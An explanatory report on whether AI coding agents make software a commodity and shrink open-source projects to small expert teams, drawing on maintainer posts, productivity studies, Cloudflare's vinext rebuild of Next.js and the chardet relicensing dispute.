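# Does AI-assisted coding make software a commodity and shrink open-source projects to small expert teams?

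## How open-source projects work and what the small-team argument claims

Open-source software has source code (the text that programmers write) that anyone may read, use, change and redistribute under the terms of its licence. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, traces the idea to an incident in 1980, when the AI Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a new Xerox printer and the programmer Richard Stallman could not obtain its source code. Stallman had changed the old printer's software so that it told people when their jobs were done, and he could not do the same for the new printer without its code.

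A later justification concerned quality. In 1998 the programmer Eric S. Raymond published "The Cathedral and the Bazaar". *Our era of sprawling, idiosyncratic tooling* (2026) summarises its contrast between a cathedral, which an exclusive team plans and builds behind closed doors, and a bazaar, where anyone on the internet can contribute code and comment on it. Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and he favoured the bazaar because more people looking at a program would find more of its faults.

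Coding agents are AI systems that read and edit a codebase, run its tests and propose finished changes with little step-by-step direction. They have led some developers to the reverse conclusion. These developers argue that if code costs almost nothing to write, a few people who know a project deeply can run it with agents and no longer need code from strangers. Judging this small-team argument requires knowing what strangers' code has done for projects until now.

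### How a change enters a project

A project keeps its code and a record of every past change in a repository, usually hosted on a site such as GitHub. Anyone may copy the repository and change the copy, which is called a fork. Only the project's maintainers can accept changes into the original, and they are responsible for maintaining it. Anyone else who proposes a change is an outside contributor.

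A change usually begins with an issue, a public post that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Someone, often a different person, writes code for it in a fork and opens a pull request, a proposal to bring that code into the original. The site shows line by line how the proposal differs from the existing version, and automated tests run on it. A maintainer then reviews the code, asking questions and requesting revisions, and finally merges the pull request (accepts it into the project) or closes it.

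Steve Ruiz (2026) recalls in *Stay away from my trash!* that in his early days he wanted more arrowheads in Excalidraw, an open-source drawing program, so he wrote the code and opened a pull request. The next day the maintainers closed it and pointed him to their rule that changes start as issues. The discussion that followed raised questions his code didn't address, such as how a user would pick the start and end of an arrow separately and whether the program needed new icons. After several rounds, he wrote another pull request, which they merged. By then he had learned what developers call context, meaning knowledge of a project's design, history, users and unwritten constraints.

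Review is slow because most of the work is not visible in the code. In a post for Symfony, a web framework, the developer of its young offshoot Symfony Language Tools writes that review includes working out what the contributor intended, judging whether the new code suits the program's overall design, making sure its tests are sound, and thinking about speed, users' privacy and whether existing set-ups will still work. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (Robles and German, 2026) explains that contributors also learn a project's conventions from review, and maintainers learn whom they can rely on. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (2026), an announcement about the web browser he works on, Andreas Kling describes people who sent patches, took responsibility for them and stayed, until "trust emerged from the work itself".

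Robles and German stress that an open-source licence covers the software and gives nobody a legal right to have a change reviewed or accepted. A project can refuse every pull request and still be open source.

### What maintainers do, and why outsiders send code

Writing code is only part of a maintainer's job. Maintainers triage issues, sorting real bugs from duplicates, misunderstandings and requests outside the project's scope. They prepare releases and answer users' questions. When someone reports a security flaw, they have to confirm it, fix it and publish a corrected version. They also settle disputes and mentor newcomers, work that the Open Source Initiative's *maintaine.rs 2025 edition* (2025), a collection of maintainers' stories, presents alongside coding.

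Outsiders contribute for mixed reasons. Some need a feature that the maintainers would never get round to building themselves, and supplying the code makes it more likely to be included. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* lists learning, visibility and career benefits alongside the wish to help. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, calls accepted contributions "a kind of currency", because GitHub displays them on a developer's profile and recruiters look there.

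For a long time, the effort of contributing kept these motives in check. In *Moving to issues as the new PRs*, a post about the open-source project goose, Douwe Osinga (2026) recalls that first-time contributors had to get the program to build, get its tests to pass and understand the code around the bug. A pull request was therefore "imperfect evidence that someone had done their homework". Agents have removed most of that effort, and low-quality submissions have increased along with this change.

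### What a coding agent can do

OpenAI (2025) introduced Codex as an agent that writes features, fixes bugs, answers questions about a codebase and proposes pull requests. Each task runs in its own isolated copy of the repository, so one person can run many at once.

The range of tasks has since widened quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well agents did the work of the company's own researchers. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. These figures cover one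 AI company's internal research tasks, which may be quite different from a volunteer project's bug list.

### The argument in four steps

Put in order, the small-team argument runs as follows.

1. Agents make code cheap to produce.
2. Software therefore becomes easy to replace, because anyone can have an agent write a substitute.
3. Context stays scarce, because it comes from long involvement with a project.
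4. A few maintainers who have context and agents therefore do better than many outsiders who send code.

Ruiz reached the conclusion from his own project, tldraw, a drawing tool whose source code is public under a licence more restrictive than an open-source one. If writing the code is the easy part, he asks, "why would I want someone else to write it?" He thinks the discussion of the Excalidraw arrowheads would take as long today as it did then, but the final coding would be "almost ceremonial". He would still want outsiders for "reporting, discussion, perspective, and care". Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, goes further, predicting in a remark quoted by the newsletter Latent Space that "large open source projects will close contributions completely".

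Bill Easton makes the fullest case that pull requests from strangers are obsolete, writing as strawgate in *Pull Requests Are Dead. Long Live Context*. Easton maintains the open-source project FastMCP and is head of product at the software company Pydantic, according to Pydantic's *Bill Easton* page. He argues that even before AI, a pull request took less effort to send than to review. Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public* calls contributions "extractive" when they take more effort to evaluate than they are worth, and Easton thinks most contributions are. Agents then cut the effort of sending a pull request to almost nothing, while reviewing one took as much effort as before. He also worries about security, because a maintainer who receives ten thousand lines from a stranger cannot inspect the prompt behind them or know the sender's motives.

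He proposes that outsiders send problems and let the maintainer's agent write the code. In his words, "The most valuable thing a contributor can give you isn't code. It's context." Core teams and trusted long-term contributors would keep using pull requests among themselves.

Easton's precedent is SQLite, a database engine found in every smartphone, which has never accepted pull requests and has had roughly 38 committers (people who can change the code directly) in its whole history. That is good evidence that a small closed group can maintain software used worldwide, but not much evidence about agents, since SQLite managed this for some 25 years, mostly without them. The security worry also has a gap. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases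 came from accounts their projects already trusted. The exemption for trusted contributors also leaves unclear how anyone would become one, if people used to earn that trust by submitting patches as strangers.

### Three objections

Sam Saffron, in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, objects that agents made code quick to generate but not quick to review, so review is now the bottleneck. *The Maintainer's Dilemma* argues that for every project with a funded maintainer, there are millions with an unpaid person facing a growing backlog. Fred Schott, who created the web framework Astro and himself turns away outside code on a newer project, told Latent Space that small teams are fragile: "you and I go on vacation — what happens?"

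Both sides use the point about review. Ruiz and Easton give the work of reviewing strangers' code as the reason to stop accepting it. The point counts against them only because maintainers must also review what their own agents write. A maintainer writing at dpc.pw takes the small-team side but concedes this. He prefers his own agent's code because he doesn't have to suspect it of malice and has already given it his style rules. But he says understanding, designing and reviewing hold him back, and he asks outsiders to help with the reviewing.

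### What would count as evidence

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that plausible code now takes little effort to produce, but people disagree about finished code. Saffron distinguishes a prototype, which shows an idea and may lack tests or contain security holes, from a change whose author has read every line and will vouch for it. He warns that getting from one to the other can take days of engineering. The claim that code now takes little effort to produce therefore gains support if maintainers ship more working changes per hour of their own time, including time spent on instructions, review and repair, and loses support if the time saved in writing is later spent on debugging. Counts of lines or pull requests can't test the claim, because agents inflate both.

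Neither Ruiz nor Easton relies on the claim that software is becoming easy to replace. That claim bears more on who will pay for a project than on who should write its code. *The source code was the moat. But not anymore*, written after three days of working with agents on the open-source database rqlite, concludes that the barrier protecting open-source software has gone. Bleasel accepts that an agent can rebuild a project in a week but answers that copying open code was never expensive, and that the value lay in trust, community, hosting and the people who had spent years on the problem. Software is turning into a commodity, a good whose versions buyers treat as interchangeable, if users move to rebuilt versions and stay with them through several years of updates, and if prices fall towards the cost of one more copy. Evidence against this would include rebuilt versions that still depend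 on the original team for fixes, and companies that pay for projects they could have copied free.

The claim that context stays scarce is the one that better agents could undo. Ruiz's experience supports the claim. His script turned his hasty notes into well-formed issues, some of which described bugs that did not exist, and strangers' agents produced fixes for them. The missing step was to read the issue and decide whether it made sense, which Ruiz could do and the strangers could not. OpenAI gives a similar reason for refusing outside code in *Contributing*, the guide for its Codex repository, which says that good changes need knowledge of the architecture, system-wide constraints and the project's plans. Some of that knowledge is private. For example, the developer of Symfony Language Tools has an agent that draws on records of past decisions, failed experiments and benchmark results that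 are not in the public repository.

Miguel de Icaza (2026) reports in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* that early AI-written fixes to his terminal library patched symptoms and reflected no understanding of the system, but that over the past year outsiders' fixes have been "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". This improvement complicates the small-team argument. A fair test would give the same issues and agents to maintainers and to outsiders. If the outsiders' changes needed no more revision, context would have become easy to get too, and the maintainers' advantage would shrink.

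A few core developers did most of the work on open-source projects before AI, as *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) notes, so a small team is not in itself evidence that small teams do better. A project would support that conclusion if it stopped accepting outside code, then fixed bugs and shipped releases at least as well as comparable open projects, and survived the departure of a maintainer. It might run an agent pipeline, its own chain of agents that sorts, fixes and reviews issues before a maintainer decides. Osinga, who wants outsiders to contribute through issues, warns that if they stop contributing altogether, the core team will probably miss problems that only outsiders run into. Continued success with outside pull requests would be evidence against the argument, and ezyang (2026), a maintainer who expects higher standards from newcomers, thinks a productive relationship with them is still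 possible.

Evidence of faster coding appears within weeks, but Robles and German expect that a shortage of new maintainers may take years to become visible.

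## How much cheaper code generation lowers the cost of finished software

The small-team argument starts from the claim that agents make code cheap to produce, but writing code is only one stage of producing software. Before anyone writes a change, somebody has to decide exactly what it should do (specification). Afterwards, somebody has to review and test the code, combine it with other changes made in the meantime (integration), and package the result as a release, a numbered version that people can install. The program then needs maintenance for as long as anyone uses it. How much cheaper the finished software becomes depends on how much of the total cost came from writing code and on what happens to the cost of the other stages.

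### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster, and it applies here as well. Suppose a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) for the unchanged part plus p/s for the faster part, so the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

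1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a feature takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent writing code, then making the writing ten times faster cuts those 30 hours to 3 and the total to 73, so the whole job is 1.37 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, and the job would be only 1.43 times faster. A share of 30% is a reasonable guess for ordinary software. Dubach (2026), in a blog post on AI and developer productivity, puts writing code at 25–35% of the software life cycle, which gives a maximum speedup of between 1.33 and 1.54 times.

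The formula is misleading when the other 70 hours change. If an agent's code takes longer to check and repair than a colleague's would, 27 extra hours of that work (39% more) would cancel the whole gain. But agents may also help with testing and review. Doing half of the 70 hours twice as fast would cut the total to 55.5 hours and make the job 1.8 times faster, well above the supposed ceiling.

Agents now run tests and comment on proposed changes, but their effect on total workload is mixed. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied open-source projects after GitHub introduced an AI reviewer in February 2025. Maintainers got through people's pull requests faster, but those from automated accounts took longer, and so many more pull requests arrived that the maintainers' total workload rose. Most of the automated accounts were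 simple rule-following bots, so the slowdown may not apply to coding agents.

### Cheap code changes what people build

The formula's second problem is that it describes a fixed list of work, while people change their list when part of it becomes faster to do. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, gives an example in a May note. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The old list now takes six hours, a gain of 33%, as Amdahl's law gives for p = 0.5 and s = 2. But the engineer still divides the day equally, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. Without AI, that new list would have taken twelve hours, which looks like a gain of 50%.

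Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the value of the day's work rises by an amount between the other two estimates. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%. The three estimates differ more as the speed-up grows. When METR assumed pull requests were five times faster, the estimates were 67%, 124% and 200%.

Amdahl's law therefore gives the low estimate, because it leaves out the benefit of switching to work that has become cheaper. Asking developers how long their work would have taken without AI, as is usually done, gives the high estimate, because it can include low-value jobs they took on only because AI made them cheap. METR calls these jobs "Cadillac tasks", and Epoch AI warns that they may also inflate its own estimate of the engineering effort behind OpenAI's Codex.

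Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer the gain in useful work from the amount of code produced. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If work other than coding took half of everyone's time and were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most double, so the eightfold rise does not fit that assumption. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though others at METR disagree. The conclusion depends on each new line being worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful because agents tend to write longer code for the same job and people use them for jobs they would once have skipped.

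### From lines of code to releases

To see how much of the gain reaches users, someone has to measure the same developers at several stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper that the US National Bureau of Economic Research published in May, did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared three generations of tools:

- autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and which they studied among people who subscribed to GitHub's Copilot assistant in 2022
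- synchronous agents, such as Claude Code run locally, which edit files and run code while the developer watches
- asynchronous agents, such as Codex run remotely, which take a task away and come back with a pull request.

The researchers combined public GitHub histories up to March 2026 with confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot. Some tools leave public traces. Claude Code, for instance, reads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so the researchers dated adoption from the first time a developer saved a change to such a file.

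Simply comparing adopters with everyone else would be misleading, because people often pick up a tool when they are about to be busy, and many apparent non-adopters use AI privately. The researchers therefore paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had not visibly adopted the tool. They measured each developer's weekly output relative to their own earlier average and took the difference within each pair.

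The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, and "projects" counts the repositories a developer worked on. For synchronous agents, the commit figure excludes commits in agents' own pull requests. For asynchronous agents, the figures cover what the agents submitted and leave out releases, because these agents cannot publish them directly.

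| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | – | 1.3 times |

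A seventeenfold increase in code goes with 30% more releases. The combined column adds up the three separate gains, but the researchers did not follow any one group through all three, since the people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 are a different sample from those who adopted agents in 2025.

The autocomplete result agrees with evidence from experiments. Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled three trials in which companies gave autocomplete to a random subset of 4,867 developers, and found that those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. The main worry about the estimate for agents is that people adopt them at the start of a busy spell. Demirer and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on two tools without AI. Commits rose briefly after people bought a paid GitHub subscription, with no lasting effect.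 They settled about 23% higher after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, compared with 109% higher for synchronous agents.

The release figure is much less certain than the others. Most developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers had to leave them out. Among the rest, releases rose 29% for Claude Code users but only 1% for users of GitHub's synchronous agent and 0.2% for Codex users, so the 20% average seems to depend heavily on one tool or on the kind of person who chose it. Releases also vary in size, so a project that releases monthly but starts fitting twice as many fixes into each version shows no increase. This may account for some of the apparent shrinkage.

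#### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the human effort stays the same, the later stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage's output responds to more input from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is how easily that input can replace human effort. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can make up for scarce reviewing, but when it is below 1, code and reviewing have to grow together.

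The autocomplete results fit best with θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and from that the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files. Repeating the step gives 1.30 times as many commits and finally 1.09 times as many releases. The measured values were 1.51 for files, 1.36 for commits and 1.10 for releases. With these parameters, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by no more than 59% and releases by less than 10%.

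Synchronous agents raised releases by 20%, above that limit, which fits the researchers' view that agents also help with stages after the code is written. They expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take over more of those stages. The model is deliberately crude and holds human effort at each stage fixed, whereas a developer who saves an hour of typing can spend it on review.

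#### Whether anyone uses the extra software

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions went from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month, and Google Play's long decline in new apps turned into a modest recovery. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

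More new apps were released in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but each month's new apps together drew no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier groups had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or they may be competing for a fixed amount of attention, and the data do not show which. Either way, these results are a reason not to treat the number of programs published as a measure of useful software.

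### METR's trials with open-source developers

The developers in METR's 2025 trial were more like the maintainers in the small-team argument than the average GitHub user is. From February to June 2025, 16 experienced contributors worked on 246 tasks from their own lists, in mature projects where they had about five years' experience on average. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, according to a METR passage quoted in Marcus's *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*. Tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

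That result is now out of date because the tools and how people use them have changed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

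METR also explains why these estimates are probably too low. More developers now refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Among participants, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also reduced participation. Timing became unreliable too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks developers had probably become faster by early 2026 but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

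METR has since tried three other methods, each with its own bias.

In February 2026, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and the estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats this as a soft upper limit. In a small sample of eight pull requests, the staff member would not have done three and a half of them without AI. The savings also apply only to hours spent with the agent. METR's example is a researcher who now spends four hours coding at four times the old speed and four hours in meetings, and who gets 2.5 times as much done overall. Amdahl's law gives the same result with s = 4 and p = 0.8, because p is the share of time spent coding before the speed-up, when the same work would have taken sixteen hours of coding and four of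 meetings. Using the share after the speed-up, p = 0.5, would wrongly give 1.6.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April. The median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. METR's own staff, who knew how far participants in the 2025 trial had misjudged themselves, gave the lowest estimates. METR could check the public output of two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

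The newest measurement compares two AI models with each other, not with unaided work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in late November 2026, all participants had to make an AI training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial did not measure how either group would have done without AI, and agents are unusually well suited to a task with one number to improve. But if a change of model alone can make that much difference, measurements of 2025 tools probably understate what maintainers can do with the newest ones.

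### What happens to a whole project

A developer can get faster while the project slows down, because each change also takes other people's time. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, looked for this effect in open-source projects on GitHub in 2021 and 2022, when Copilot was an autocomplete tool. They had GitHub's private data on where developers used Copilot. They compared projects that adopted it with projects that did not, weighting the non-adopters so that their activity over time matched that of the adopters before adoption.

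Code contributions rose by 5.9% with the AI coding tool, as more people contributed (up 3.4%) and each contributed more (up 2.1%). The time needed to merge a contribution rose by 8%, with a larger increase for occasional contributors than for core developers. More people joined the discussion of each change, and each wrote more. Projects still merged more contributions in good time than they would have without the tool.

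These effects are much smaller than those of agents, as expected from a tool that only completed lines. More recent evidence from companies suggests that the pattern held for newer tools. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms through 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries. Both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. These firms had paid staff, so volunteers' lack of time is not the only reason unreviewed changes pile up.

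### How far the first step holds

Code has become much cheaper to write, but how much this lowers the cost of finished software depends heavily on the kind of software. In a small tool that one person builds for personal use, writing code may be 90% of the work, because nobody reviews it and no other users need to be able to upgrade. If an AI agent makes writing code ten times faster, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster. In a database engine that other companies depend on, writing code might be 20% of the work, so the same agent makes the whole job 1.2 times faster. These percentages are illustrative, but the difference may explain why people who have just built something in a weekend disagree with people who maintain widely used software about how cheap software has become.

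For established projects, the evidence supports a moderate gain, too small for a few people to replace the work of many, as the small-team argument assumes. The gain may not stay moderate, however. Most of the data on agents come from 2025, and among early adopters of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model that November.

The largest gap in the evidence is the cost of maintenance. Demirer and colleagues followed adopters for 30 weeks, which is too short to learn whether agent-written code is cheap or expensive to change two years later. If it is expensive, a small team will bear most of that cost.

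## Whether software becomes a commodity when it can be rebuilt cheaply

The moderate gains that researchers have measured come from people extending programs that already have users. Rebuilding a program that someone else has finished is much easier for an agent. In February 2026, an engineer at Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites, had an agent reproduce much of the web framework Next.js in about a week for roughly $1,100. Cases like this have led some developers and investors to conclude that software is becoming a commodity.

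### What the word commodity claims

A commodity's price falls towards the cost of one more unit because buyers have no reason to pay more for one seller's version than for another's. A miller who buys wheat of a given grade doesn't care which farm grew it, and a farmer who asks more than the market price sells nothing. One more unit of software is one more copy, and the blogger Joost describes the cost of serving the ten-thousandth user as "rounding-error close to zero".

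People who call software a commodity often run together four different claims:

- the code is free to copy
- the code is cheap to rewrite
- buyers treat rival products as interchangeable
- prices are falling.

Open-source code has always been free to copy, but free databases have never been interchangeable, because moving a company's data and retraining its staff is expensive. Makers of closed programs can charge for them even though copies cost almost nothing to make, because copyright forbids copying and rival programs differ slightly. Coding agents directly lower only the cost of rewriting software. This may bring in more rivals, but prices fall only if customers are willing to switch.

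Suppose a rival sells a rebuilt version at price r. A customer thinks the original is worth v more than the rebuilt version, perhaps because it is more reliable, and would have to spend s to switch. The customer stays as long as the original's price p satisfies

p ≤ r + v + s

If r is $5 a month, v is $10 and s is $3, the original's seller can charge up to $18 a month. Competition among rebuilders lowers r, and an agent that also does the work of moving lowers s. But while v stays at $10, the seller can still charge $10 more than the cheapest rival. Software is a commodity only when v and s are both close to zero.

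### How an agent rebuilds a program

Next.js is a free framework for building websites. It controls, for instance, which page appears at each address and whether the server or the visitor's browser prepares it. Vercel develops most of Next.js and earns money by hosting sites built with it. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner describes making vinext, a replacement that Cloudflare could host more easily.

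Faulkner spent a couple of hours with Claude deciding on the architecture and the order of work. Then he gave the agent one task at a time, such as reproducing the functions that return the current page's address. The agent wrote the code and some tests, then ran the whole test suite. If everything passed, he merged the change, and if not, the agent read the error messages and tried again. Other agents reviewed the pull requests and dealt with the review comments. Faulkner regularly had to correct the agent, because it sometimes wrote plausible code that behaved differently from Next.js.

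Cloudflare had tried to rebuild Next.js before and failed. Faulkner attributes the difference to better models, Next.js's extensive documentation and thousands of tests, and Vite, a free build tool that already did much of the difficult work. He thinks the project would have gone much worse if any one of these had been missing.

Whether an agent could rebuild another program depends mostly on the program's tests. An automated test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer, so a large test suite describes the program's behaviour in a form a computer can check. An agent with such a suite can find many of its own mistakes without waiting for a person. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *tldraw issue* that a comprehensive suite is now enough to rebuild any open-source library from scratch, possibly in another programming language. Agents run by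 the developer Theo Browne did something close to this in October 2026. According to Bleasel, they translated the compiler for the programming language TypeScript from Go into Rust, and the result passes nearly all of the compiler's conformance tests.

Gergely, in *The Pulse*, estimates that AI sped up the work on vinext at least a hundredfold, while developers report an average gain from AI of about 10%. The 10% is lower than METR's survey suggests, and the hundredfold figure is a guess, but a large difference makes sense. When developers rebuild a program, the original developers have already decided what it should do, and the tests make the result easier to check. Agents can therefore speed up nearly the whole job, which by Amdahl's law allows a much larger overall gain.

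### What became of the Next.js rebuild

Faulkner made the first commit to vinext on 13 February, and Cloudflare announced it on 24 February. He reported that it covered 94% of the Next.js API, the functions and conventions that Next.js websites rely on. In an early benchmark on a single test site, vinext prepared the site for release up to four times faster than Next.js. It had about 67,000 lines of code, compared with 194,000 in the core of Next.js, although Gergely points out that vinext did not have to support older features.

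A member of the Next.js team who posts as @feedthejim disputed the 94%. He said it came from a checklist of 52 features that counted partial support, and that vinext passed only 10–20% of Next.js's own 13,708 test cases, depending on how the tests ran. Vercel is a competitor with an interest in the answer, but the two figures are compatible, because a feature that works in the simple case can count on the checklist and still fail most of the tests for harder cases.

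The security problems were more serious. Vercel's chief executive, posting as @rauchg, reported seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. In *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, the security researchers Pedhapati and Jaiswal confirmed 24 flaws by hand, four of them critical and five of little or no consequence. One flaw meant that vinext could save a response containing one user's private data and show it to another user. Next.js avoids this with a rule against sharing saved responses when a request carries login details. The rule grew out of past failures and appears in neither the documentation nor the tests, so the agent could not learn it from them. This is the kind of context that outsiders lack, according to the small-team argument.

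Cloudflare fixed the reported flaws and continued to develop vinext. ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* reports that the first beta came about 20 weeks after the initial one-week build. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) announced version 1.0 on 28 September, about seven and a half months after the first commit, and described it as ready for production. Cloudflare now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js sites on its hosting service. Vinext's different design has also had a security benefit. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) says that a group of flaws disclosed in May did not affect vinext's latest release.

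The vinext prototype took a week and the product took more than half a year, still far less than the years a team would once have needed. But Cloudflare still depends on the Next.js team. Bleasel reports that Cloudflare's agents follow the experimental versions of Next.js every day so that vinext can keep up with changes that Vercel pays people to design.

Next.js was already free, so any effect of vinext on prices would show up in hosting. Bleasel compares Cloudflare's move to the programmer Joel Spolsky's 2002 advice that companies make whatever customers need alongside their product as cheap as possible. Gergely thinks Cloudflare can now undercut Vercel, because Vercel pays to develop Next.js. Cloudflare also supplies instructions that a customer's own agent can follow to move a site to vinext, which makes switching easier. The company has since tried the method on a larger target, the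 open-source publishing system WordPress. Cloudflare's *Introducing EmDash* (2026) presents a beta version of a successor to WordPress after two months of work by agents.

### Rewriting a program to change its licence

Copyright protects a program's code, not what the program does. New code that an agent writes to reproduce a program's behaviour may therefore not be bound by the original's licence. The clearest test so far is chardet, a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding.

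Mark Pilgrim released chardet in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same terms. A later maintainer, Dan Blanchard, wanted Python's standard library to include it, but the LGPL was an obstacle. In early March 2026 he published version 7.0.0, a rewrite made with Claude, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including in closed products. Blanchard reports that the new version is 41 times faster and has about 22 files instead of 100. He wrote none of the code by hand but says he worked on designing and reviewing every part.

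In *The relicensing of chardet*, Corbet (2026) reports Pilgrim's objection that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. The rewrite was not a clean-room implementation, in which people who have never seen the original code work only from a description of what it does. Blanchard replied that he had produced independent code another way, by starting in an empty repository and telling Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* reports that a plagiarism detector found an average similarity of 0.04% between the new code and the old.

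Corbet gives two reasons why that figure doesn't settle the matter. A translation of chardet into another programming language would also score very low, yet most people would still call it a derived work. Claude had also almost certainly seen earlier versions in its training data, and Willison noticed that it had opened the old code at one point in the rewrite. But Richard Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, sees no basis for requiring the old licence, because nobody has identified copyrightable material from the old versions in the new one (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meeker, a lawyer who specialises in open source, examines the same question in *The Chardet Controversy*, and Bleasel says she thinks Fontana is probably right. No court had ruled on the question by the end of October.

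If Fontana is right, a company that relies on its licence to keep competitors away has lost much of its protection. But the chardet case offers little evidence on whether products become interchangeable, because no rival took its users. Blanchard had made nearly 700 commits to the project, against 48 by the next most active person. He fits the small-team argument because he had years of context and used an agent to do what had previously been too much work.

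Some users did not treat the new version of chardet as a simple replacement, even though it had the same name and a similar purpose. In *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, Feldroy (2026) describes releasing a new version of Cookiecutter, a tool for starting software projects, and finding that it displayed a warning about chardet. One of the libraries Cookiecutter used required a chardet version below 7. Updating that library would normally have meant changing a number, but Feldroy first had to think through the licence dispute.

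### Projects that closed, or joked about it

The day after Cloudflare announced vinext, Willison linked to a proposal at tldraw, Ruiz's drawing tool, to move its tests to a private repository. The apparent aim was to stop people from using an agent to rebuild tldraw from them. Willison took the proposal seriously but corrected his post after Ruiz said it was mostly a joke. The tests stayed public. Ruiz said that moving them would slow down tldraw's own developers, and that the value lay in making good product decisions, however the team produced the code.

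Keeping tests private is still an option. SQLite publishes its core tests but, as Gergely notes, keeps its most thorough suite closed and sells access to it. The developer jmmv considered doing something similar but found it awkward in practice and contrary to the spirit of free software. He also wondered about adopting the AGPL, a strict licence that requires even companies that only host the software to share their changes. That would help against someone who modifies his code, but probably not against someone who has an agent rewrite it, if Blanchard's view of chardet prevails.

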